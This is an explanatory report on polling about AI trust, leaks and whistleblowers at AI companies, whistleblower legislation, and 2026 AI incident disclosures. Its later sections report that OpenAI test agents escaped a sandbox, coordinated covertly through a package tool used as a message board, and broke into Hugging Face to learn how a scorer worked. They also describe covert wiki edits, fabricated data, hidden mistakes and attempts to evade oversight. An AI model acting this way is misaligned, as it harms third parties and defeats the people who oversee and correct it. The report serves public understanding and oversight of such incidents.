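The wording of the questions strongly affects the results. Gallup, Annenberg and Pew offered a middle answer, and between 35% and 52% of people chose it. Offering that answer probably explains much of the gap between Gallup's 39% and the Ipsos poll's 57%, reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

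All five questions are about the technology, and people can fear AI for reasons unrelated to its makers' honesty. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) measures trust more directly. In May 2026, 27% of adults trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. But "businesses" includes companies that only use AI, such as a bank with a chatbot, as well as those that build the models.

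Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 45% of Americans did not trust the leaders of AI companies at all, and another 29% trusted them "not so much".

Questions about named people are less reliable. *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International, 2026) reports that more than 75% of Americans aged 18 to 34 in an August 2026 CNBC and Generation Lab survey did not trust Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to act responsibly with AI. Yet 83% of the people surveyed in early October for Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) were not familiar with him. Young adults may know him a little better than other people do, but hardly enough to account for the difference. Many of those surveyed in August were probably judging AI companies in general.

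Distrust has not stopped people from using AI, though surveys conflict on whether use is rising. Navigator, a progressive polling project, found that 56% of Americans used AI weekly in October, up seven points since December 2025. More than a third of those who disliked AI used it weekly. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that near-daily use fell from 22% in early spring to 16% in the summer.

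### The same question before and after

Between July and October 2026, AI companies disclosed several alarming incidents and the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. To measure whether these events changed opinion, the same pollster must have asked the same question before and after them. Comparisons between different pollsters can mislead. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) cites a January Fox News poll in which 59% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) gives 71% from an Economist/YouGov poll in May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64% from a late September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. These differences more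 likely come from the polls' wording and samples than from alarm rising in spring and easing in the months when the worst news came out.

Even one pollster's trend can mislead if the pollster changes its methods. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) warn that differences from their older telephone polls may come from the move to online questionnaires.

Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm or good in daily life is the closest to a proper test. *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the share expecting more harm rose 11 points in a year to 55% in March 2026. In the September poll it was 53%, so the rise came before the summer's disclosures and no visible change followed them. Pew's longer series shows a similar pattern. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited jumped from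 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. It was still 52% in June 2026, after many resignations and leaks at AI companies in the intervening years.

Neither series measures trust in AI developers, and Quinnipiac's September poll preceded the events of October. Gallup's yearly question about businesses may help, but its latest reading predates the disclosures and the next is unlikely before 2027.

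The only clear shift in public opinion in the autumn was in AI's favour. Navigator found that 42% of respondents viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September, compared with 46% favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October. That ten-point change in the gap is slightly more than the eight points or so that chance alone could produce if each poll had about 1,000 respondents, a common size. Among Republicans the gap changed by 16 points. President Trump had recently held a summit with technology executives and argued that AI companies should regulate themselves, which seems a likelier cause of the Republican shift than anything in a safety report.

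That example shows how little a poll can reveal about one event among many. The change between two polls reflects everything that happened in between, plus any existing trend and sampling error. In September 2026 alone, Americans heard about Coxon's resignation, calls from AI leaders to slow down and an election campaign in which data centres were under debate. Level polls would rule out a large effect from the disclosures only if nothing else had pushed opinion the other way. A large change would be just as hard to attribute to any one event.

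Interviewing the same people twice removes some of the uncertainty. Annenberg, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed 1,241 people in early spring and again in summer 2026. Opposition to new data centres in their own area rose by about 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 16. Respondents' expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. People can evidently change their minds about a specific local issue within months while their general view of the technology stays the same, so a broad question about AI may miss a loss of trust in one company. Annenberg finished its interviews on 19 July, too early to cover most of the disclosures.

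After Haugen's leak, the message-testing firm Grow Progress isolated the effect of a single message by randomly assigning people to see either it or an unrelated one. The message attacked Haugen and opposed regulation of Facebook. The firm's *Regulating Facebook* reports that the message cut support for regulation by 10 points. The firm sells this kind of test, and an opinion given minutes after reading a message may not last. Still, the result suggests that a leak's effect on opinion depends partly on whether people trust the leaker.

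### Does distrust spread?

Some of the best evidence that one company's scandal hurts its competitors comes from Volkswagen. In September 2015, American regulators accused the company of fitting diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues compared other German brands' sales with the sales they would have expected without the scandal. They estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart together lost about 105,000 American sales, worth $5.2 billion, although competitors normally gain when buyers leave a brand. Most of the loss came from damage to the reputation of German carmakers as a group.

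Michelle Roehm and Alice Tybout found clearer limits to this effect in experiments published in 2006. They told people about a scandal at one company and measured their opinion of its competitors. Distrust spread mainly when the competitor seemed similar to the company at fault. When people had not connected the two, a denial by the competitor could backfire by making them suspicious. An AI company that hurries to say its models would never escape a test may raise suspicion in the same way.

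Consumers seem to distinguish among AI brands. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), trust in Elon Musk's company xAI fell by 5.5 points while trust in Google's Gemini rose by 6. Trust in ChatGPT and Gemini rose in nearly every country the report tracked, with distrust concentrated in rich English-speaking ones. These figures don't isolate the effect of any scandal, but they are evidence against a general collapse of trust in the industry.

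Whether distrust of companies spreads to their regulators is difficult to test in the United States because party loyalty strongly affects trust in government. AP-NORC (2026) found that between 2024 and 2026, when the presidency changed hands, the share of people with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. Any effect of a company's leaked documents would be tiny compared with those swings. Americans may also distrust a company and turn to the government for help. In the Post's 2021 poll, 56% said Facebook had a negative effect on society, and 64% wanted the government to do more about privacy online, according to The Hill's *Poll finds distrust of Facebook, TikTok and Instagram*.

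Public trust in science has stayed fairly stable. The tobacco archive showed that companies had paid scientists for decades to obscure the evidence, yet the share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in the scientific community stayed near 40% in the General Social Survey from the 1970s to the late 2010s. Leaks of scientists' own private papers may do more damage. In November 2009 someone published more than 1,000 emails stolen from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and critics said they showed the researchers manipulating data. Several inquiries later cleared the researchers of fraud. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues compared American surveys from before and after and found a significant loss of trust in climate scientists, mostly among people with conservative politics or a strongly individualist outlook. William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith studied internet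 searches and found that public interest in the affair faded within weeks. The two results are compatible, since people can stop looking up a scandal and still distrust the scientists involved.

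## What AI company leaks and departures changed up to mid-2026

AI developers have had far less time than cigarette makers to accumulate internal research on harm. Between 2024 and mid-2026, insiders disclosed mostly contracts, internal rules and their own accounts of how the companies worked. Such material is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is, but fairly good evidence of how companies treat the risk and the employees who worry about it.

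### OpenAI's exit agreements

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to handle very capable AI responsibly. The company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Departing employees who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. His stake was worth about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI.

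He mentioned his refusal on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and on 17 May the news site Vox published the terms. The terms barred former staff even from revealing that the agreement existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause embarrassed him and that he had not known about it. Vox then obtained company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI similar powers. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and was releasing most of them from the promise.

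OpenAI had used restrictive exit terms for years and dropped them within days of the article, without an order from any court or regulator. The evidence that a disclosure caused a change is rarely this clear. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* attributes the change to media coverage and notes that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

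The number of people the retreat freed is harder to establish. AIWI cites a LessWrong post that counted more than 500 former employees under such agreements and only five who had publicly confirmed their release. The number released may be higher, since people who are free to criticise OpenAI have no particular reason to announce it.

The agreements dealt with staff rather than harm, so they were not internal safety documents, but they affect how much weight outsiders should give to former employees' silence. Before May 2024, someone could have taken the shortage of complaints from former OpenAI staff as a good sign, without knowing what those people stood to lose by complaining.

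Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, resigned that same spring. He wrote on X that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products", as Nolan (2025) recalls in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*. OpenAI set up a board safety committee at the end of May, but it also dissolved Leike's team. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a list of disclosures insiders made through journalists, records that the company closed a second team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026.

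### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Seven signed by name, including Kokotajlo. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously.

The letter, which revealed no secrets, argued that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from voicing concerns. It added that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect reports of lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet illegal. It asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk, to tolerate open criticism, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It also asked them not to punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels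 had failed.

That last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed, and details of a model's weaknesses could help competitors or attackers as well as the public. The signers tried to limit that risk by saying that staff should not release trade secrets unnecessarily, but people inside a company may disagree about what is necessary.

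OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous hotline. It later published its whistleblowing policy, which no other leading developer had done by the summer of 2025. The letter probably had a larger effect on legislators, who now had a specific gap in the law to fill.

### Days instead of months for safety tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its main models from months to days. According to AIWI's summary, testers said that some dangerous abilities had emerged only two months into an earlier six-month test, and that they had tested earlier versions of models rather than the released ones.

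OpenAI replied that it had automated much of the work and that the versions it tested were essentially the same as the final ones. This may be true, and the length of a test is a poor measure of its quality. But automated tests are best at finding dangers people have already thought of, and the testers' example concerned dangers that took people time to discover. The article relied on people's accounts rather than test records, so outsiders could not determine who was right. METR, an independent evaluator, said in its report on OpenAI's o3 model that it had relatively little time for testing.

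AIWI says the results included scrutiny from Congress and a changed debate about the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. Congress did not go on to pass a rule on testing time. OpenAI revised the framework a few days after the article, too soon for the revision to be a response. The new version allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

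### Meta's chatbot guidelines

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of a leaked Meta document, more than 200 pages long, on what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, false medical information if it carried a disclaimer, and some racist arguments. AIWI notes that Meta's legal and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

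Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about flirting with children after Reuters asked about them but before the article appeared. Senator Josh Hawley announced an inquiry the day after publication. Forty-four state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies on 25 August, warning that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. Four days later, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with them. It also limited which chatbot characters teenagers could use.

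The document clearly prompted the inquiry and the letter, since Hawley and the attorneys general both referred to it. AIWI also credits it with an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which in September ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children from companion chatbots. That link is weaker because parents had already sued a chatbot company over a teenager's death, and a widely reported suit against OpenAI came twelve days after the Reuters article.

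Meta changed course much faster after this leak than after Haugen's. One reason is that the document was a set of rules rather than a study, so people could object to written permission for a chatbot to flirt with a child without having to evaluate statistics. Another is that deleting a few passages costs a company far less than redesigning a feed that keeps people on its app.

The document did not show how often chatbots had held such conversations. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised version, so the public could read only the old rules.

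Meta's changes were proportionate because they addressed what the document permitted. In October 2025, Hawley and other senators went further and introduced a bill to ban AI companions for everyone under 18. The leaked rules alone cannot justify a ban that broad, because it would cover companies that never allowed such conversations. The bill's supporters also relied on the teenagers' deaths.

### The Mythos draft

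In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft announcement of a new model, Claude Mythos. In the draft, it described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities and warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reports that Anthropic closed public access to the files after Fortune alerted it, and that the company confirmed it was testing the model.

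Nobody had selected the files. They also included discarded images, plans for a private retreat for European chief executives and an item whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave.

The draft was alarming, but it gave legislators little to accuse Anthropic of hiding. The company had written it for publication, and it already described a cautious release that would give cyber defenders access first. The leak made the news public sooner but did not prompt that caution. By contrast, the OpenAI contracts and Meta's rules embarrassed the companies because they were hard to reconcile with their public statements.

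The draft was also marketing, so it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's researchers believed than an internal test report would have been.

### What 22 cases add up to

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, or AIWI, has made the broadest attempt to count what such disclosures achieve. It found more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies, kept those about AI safety or the leading AI developers, and has published 22. Sixteen of these were anonymous disclosures made between March 2025 and February 2026. The six with named whistleblowers are:

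| Whistleblower | Company | Subject | Result, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, with Right to Warn | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Silence about AI risks | Influence on SB 53, a California law |
| Frances Haugen | Facebook | Harm from social media | Influence on EU and British laws |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | Safety of driver assistance | Recall of 2 million vehicles |
| Jack Poulson | Google | Censored search engine for China | Google ended the project |
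| Timnit Gebru | Google | Risks of language models | Changes to Google's ethics staff and policy |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | Violent and sexual AI images | Changes to the product |

AIWI concludes that all six cases affected the company involved, but that only Kokotajlo's and Haugen's significantly influenced new legislation. Its standard for an effect on the company is low. It counts greater public or regulatory scrutiny, so a case that produced only bad headlines would qualify. Disclosures that nobody noticed are also unlikely to become case studies, so these results do not mean that the next insider's disclosure will have an effect.

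Some of the results have other plausible causes. The US road safety agency had been investigating Tesla's driver assistance software since August 2021 because of a series of crashes. AIWI also points out that French police raided offices of Elon Musk's company xAI days after former employees spoke to the Washington Post in February 2026, but Paris prosecutors had been investigating Musk's platform X since early 2025. Even for Kokotajlo, AIWI concedes in its announcement of the review that the direct link to policy is "unknown", although it also says there that his case influenced several pieces of legislation.

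AIWI is an advocacy group that helps insiders find lawyers and wants more of them to speak up. It worked from public sources and invited the whistleblowers to comment, but did not contact the companies. Its counts also contain small errors, since the summary attributes six of the anonymous cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, while the list contains seven and six. A few of the sixteen cases are barely insider disclosures, such as OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics, which the recipients made public.

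The review is more useful as a record of how people disclose. Nearly all the anonymous sources went to journalists, and people who gave their names could face serious personal consequences. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 but was still out of work when AIWI published the review. Companies also seem to have become more guarded. AIWI lists reports that OpenAI grew reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms and traced leaks using a custom version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages.

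### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first US state law to include whistleblower protections for AI employees, according to AIWI. It bars the largest AI developers from punishing certain staff for reporting certain dangers, and from using contracts to prevent those reports. These developers must also give staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and tell anyone who uses it how the company is responding.

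Most criticism of California's AI whistleblower protections concerns their limited scope. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) faults late amendments for narrowing who is eligible and weakening the safeguards. The final text covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Sayidali and colleagues object to the threshold for danger, which is more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

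Their criticism leaves out the law's second ground for protection, which covers an employee who reports that the company has broken SB 53 itself. This ground may be more useful than the first, because it is easier to show that a company ignored its published safety policy than that its model could kill 50 people. There is also a case for a high threshold, since the rest of SB 53 deals with catastrophes and California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report ordinary lawbreaking to the authorities.

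A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go considerably further.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing or managing serious risks | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| Dangers covered | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security |
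| Lawbreaking covered | Breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law connected with AI |
| Protected audiences outside the company | State attorney general and federal authorities | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
| Going to the press | Not protected | Not protected |

AIWI's cases show why the last row matters so much. The Meta employee who leaked the chatbot rules and the people who described OpenAI's testing all went to journalists, and neither measure would have protected them for doing so. Legislators may hope that insiders with a safe official channel will use it instead. That could work for dangers a regulator has the power to stop, but Meta changed its chatbot rules because a reporter asked about them.

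The exit agreements probably had some influence on SB 53, which bans silencing contracts like those Kokotajlo exposed. But SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, already included protections for AI whistleblowers. Kokotajlo had publicly supported that bill, so he may have helped sustain support for such protections without originating the idea.

### The federal bill and the defence bill

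The evidence of influence is better in Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman about OpenAI's agreements in August 2024 and introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, almost exactly a year after the Vox article. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Coons's office, and *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, both give AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements as the reason for the bill.

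The bill would let a worker who suffered retaliation seek reinstatement, double back pay and compensation. The worker would have to show only that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation. That standard matters because companies can usually offer another explanation. In January 2026, for instance, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied.

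The most detailed criticism of the bill comes from people who want it to pass. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object that the bill covers a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond". A whistleblower would have to prove both the danger and the poor response, and a company could point to almost any action as a response. The clause sensibly discourages reports about problems a company is already fixing. But the bill does not define an appropriate response, so an employee could not know in advance whether a report was protected.

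Gitau and colleagues also point out that the bill omits researchers at independent evaluators, who may test a model without being employees or contractors of its developer. The bill's remedies do not explicitly mention equity, which OpenAI's contracts put at risk. The bill would stop a company from using a contract to punish someone for reporting to Congress or a regulator, but it would not clearly stop a company from asking someone in Kokotajlo's position to keep quiet in public.

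The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has gained support but made little progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* listed six cosponsors from both parties but no action since the day Grassley introduced it. That month, a House discussion draft on AI from Representative Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, included its own section on retaliation against whistleblowers.

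Also in June, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes but which had an unusually hard time this year. The House approved its version by only 216 votes to 212 in July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said the defence bill had come together and could pass as part of a year-end package (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Negotiators had not yet released the text, so it was unclear whether it would include the whistleblower amendment. If the amendment is left out, Grassley's own bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

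## What followed the AI disclosures of July to December 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. On 21 July OpenAI said its own models had carried out the break-in. This disclosure concerned an attack on another business, while earlier AI disclosures had mostly concerned what companies put in contracts or let chatbots say.

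The table lists the main disclosures and the responses that followed. Leaks include cases where insiders talked to reporters without permission but handed over no documents.

| Date in 2026 | Disclosure | Route | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports a break-in by an AI agent | Outside report | |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models did it | Company publication | |
| 26 August | OpenAI's full account | Company publication | OpenAI says its largest planned training run is still on hold |
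| 26 August | Report by METR and Redwood Research | Outside report | |
| 4 September | OpenAI agents' edits on a German wiki | Outside report | |
| Early September | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | Resignation | |
| 9 September | | | California enacts SB 813 and AB 1405 |
| 12 September | | | Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown and Sam Altman matches his pledge |
| 16 September | OpenAI describes six more cases | Company publication | |
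| 25 September | OpenAI agents' access to government websites | Company publication and outside reports | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 26 September | Axios reports tens of thousands of incidents | Leak | |
| 28 September | | | OpenAI says it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | The New York Times reports ignored staff warnings | Leak | White House accord with AI companies |
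| During September | | | Republican senators block two AI safety bills; subscribers and Florida go to court |
| By 9 October | | | OpenAI fires three safety researchers |
| 16 October | OpenAI's published cases reach 19 | Company publication | |
| 4 November | Reuters reports years of security warnings at OpenAI | Leak | |
| 24 November | Axios reports staff fears about unreleased models | Leak | |

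### Three accounts of one break-in

OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had been testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data to prove it succeeded. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it left out safeguards that limit cyberattacks by its public products. It kept the models in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer without direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a tool that supplied software packages, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

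OpenAI published this a day after linking its models to the break-in, and said the findings were preliminary. Others in the industry wanted more details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dodged journalists' questions two days later.

OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework promises to halt development of a model whose hacking ability reaches a "critical" level until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. Because the policy was public, critics could ask whether OpenAI's models had reached that level. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, who thought that on a plain reading of the policy these models had reached it. He conceded that the policy's vague wording left room for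 dispute. OpenAI did not say whether it agreed.

OpenAI's August account was far more damaging to the company than its July one. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, when a model in training used the package tool to leave a note for other agents. Agents then used the tool as a message board to share ways of getting online. An internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a crash of the tool in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing. They rebuilt the tool, and OpenAI resumed the tests.

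OpenAI also admitted that its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests. It calculated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, check its main findings.

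METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI, published their own report the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The report examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. It found that roughly 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

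They also gave a different motive from the one OpenAI gave in July, which was that the models wanted the test's answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and the attack did not improve their scores. The correction matters for safety because hiding the answers would not have stopped agents that were trying to fool the scorer.

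OpenAI had limited the outside investigation to events from late June to mid-July, so the public learned from the company itself about the warnings missed in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with those warnings.

The best evidence in this series of disclosures therefore came from a company, OpenAI, and from investigators it had invited in. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it, so silence would have been risky for OpenAI. Outsiders were also the first to disclose the German wiki episode. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that researchers found more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI agents that seemed to be coordinating with each other. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged the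 episode, after staying quiet about it for weeks.

### What made the companies slow down?

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" but released no documents. Within days, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to improve its models' abilities more slowly. He also promised outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems.

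*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but promised nothing similar.

The idea in the essay was already in circulation, though the dates make it look as though Coxon prompted the essay, and he may have affected its timing. After the July break-in, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. On 9 September it urged congressional offices to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Anthropic had also just disclosed the fourth case in which one of its models had reached another organisation's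 real systems during a test. Managers at both companies had reasons to slow down other than Coxon's posts.

OpenAI went further in late September. It paused training of its most capable models on the 25th, and on the 28th it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. The month's two most alarming leaks came out a day after each decision, on the 26th and the 29th. Reporters usually ask a company for comment before publishing, so OpenAI may have known about the leaks when it made these decisions.

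Even so, the pause had a more obvious trigger. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that in the days before it, OpenAI and outside researchers revealed a breach of an Australian government website, attempts to hack American ones, and 53 images from ChatGPT users that agents had posted online.

This record is evidence against the view that disclosures change little. Within ten weeks of its first post about Hugging Face, OpenAI had stopped some of its most valuable work and given up a product. Meta did not accept comparable limits until almost five years after Haugen's leak, in the middle of a trial.

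The pause's weakness is that OpenAI can reverse it whenever it likes. A spokesperson told Axios that training would resume "only when we are confident" in new safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides whether it is confident. Outsiders can see whether a company releases a model but not how fast it is improving its unreleased models.

### Washington, Sacramento and the courts

California acted first. On 9 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. The laws suit the problem exposed that summer, which was that the public had depended on a company to describe the failures of its own models. Lau and colleagues describe the laws as not stopping anyone from building or releasing a model, so the burden looks modest.

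But legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025 and had to pass them by the session's deadline at the end of August, so Coxon's resignation came too late to influence the votes. The July break-in may have won the bills some support, much as Haugen's testimony helped European and British legislation that was already under way.

In Congress, the disclosures produced proposals but no law. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) describes an "AI Kill Switch Act" as a response to the hacks by rogue models, which links it to the disclosures more clearly than California's laws. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were also negotiating a broader bill. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that this bill would require developers to design against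 catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of a dangerous model. Companies could challenge a block in federal court.

That account relies on unnamed aides and a lobbyist, and the senators had published no text by mid-September. Two details suggest the bill could be a poor response to the disclosures. Cruz said he was working on biological and nuclear threats, but the disclosures were about agents breaking into computers. The draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including the two California had just passed. Meanwhile, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

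The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed an accord with President Trump. It commits the companies to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. These measures fairly closely match the failures at OpenAI, where tests went unmonitored and early warnings did not reach the people in charge. However, a company that ignores the accord does not break the law.

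Earlier in September Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax", and on 19 September he blamed Democrats for the rising concern and promised not to hinder the industry. This is a blunt version of the view that concern about AI is a panic, and it is wrong about the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI knew its own models were involved, OpenAI then confirmed it, and outside investigators read the agents' messages.

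A milder charge of exaggeration is more plausible. OpenAI says the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and did not affect OpenAI customers' data. It also found that ChatGPT's normal setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test, so the incident is poor evidence that the public version of ChatGPT would do the same. The incident also doesn't establish that AI threatens everyone's life, though it is good evidence that a leading developer could lose control of powerful models during its own tests. Alarm did not lead to sweeping rules that autumn, and broad polls on AI showed no surge of fear.

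The companies still faced opposing legal challenges. Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that a coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law.

The subscribers' case probably depends on whether competitors make an agreement when one chief executive publicly promises to match another's promise. If they do, companies will have a reason to keep racing even when they all think the pace is dangerous. A law requiring them to slow down would largely remove the legal risk of slowing down together, which may help explain why OpenAI was asking for legislation.

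### Nineteen cases or tens of thousands?

On 16 September OpenAI published six cases of models misbehaving, for example by fabricating data or trying to hide mistakes. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that these were the first cases published under a new disclosure framework. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to escape oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. By 16 October the company's disclosure page listed 19 cases.

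On 26 September, Axios had reported a far larger number, citing unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The two figures do not count the same things, so the gap between them does not show that OpenAI was hiding almost everything.

| | OpenAI's published cases | Figure from Axios's sources |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 19 | Tens of thousands |
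| Companies | OpenAI | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| What counts | An episode that OpenAI has chosen to write up | Any incident in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic |
| Deliberate attempts to make models misbehave | Not the stated focus | Included |
| Evidence | Written case reports | Anonymous testimony, no documents |

A very large number of tests can produce such a total even if misbehaviour is rare. Mills reports that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. Misbehaviour in 5% of 400,000 runs would produce 20,000 incidents. Anthropic has published a lower rate for attempts to escape a sandbox, which its Opus 5.5 model made in 1.5% of runs in experiments where it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, it would take about 1.3 million runs to reach 20,000.

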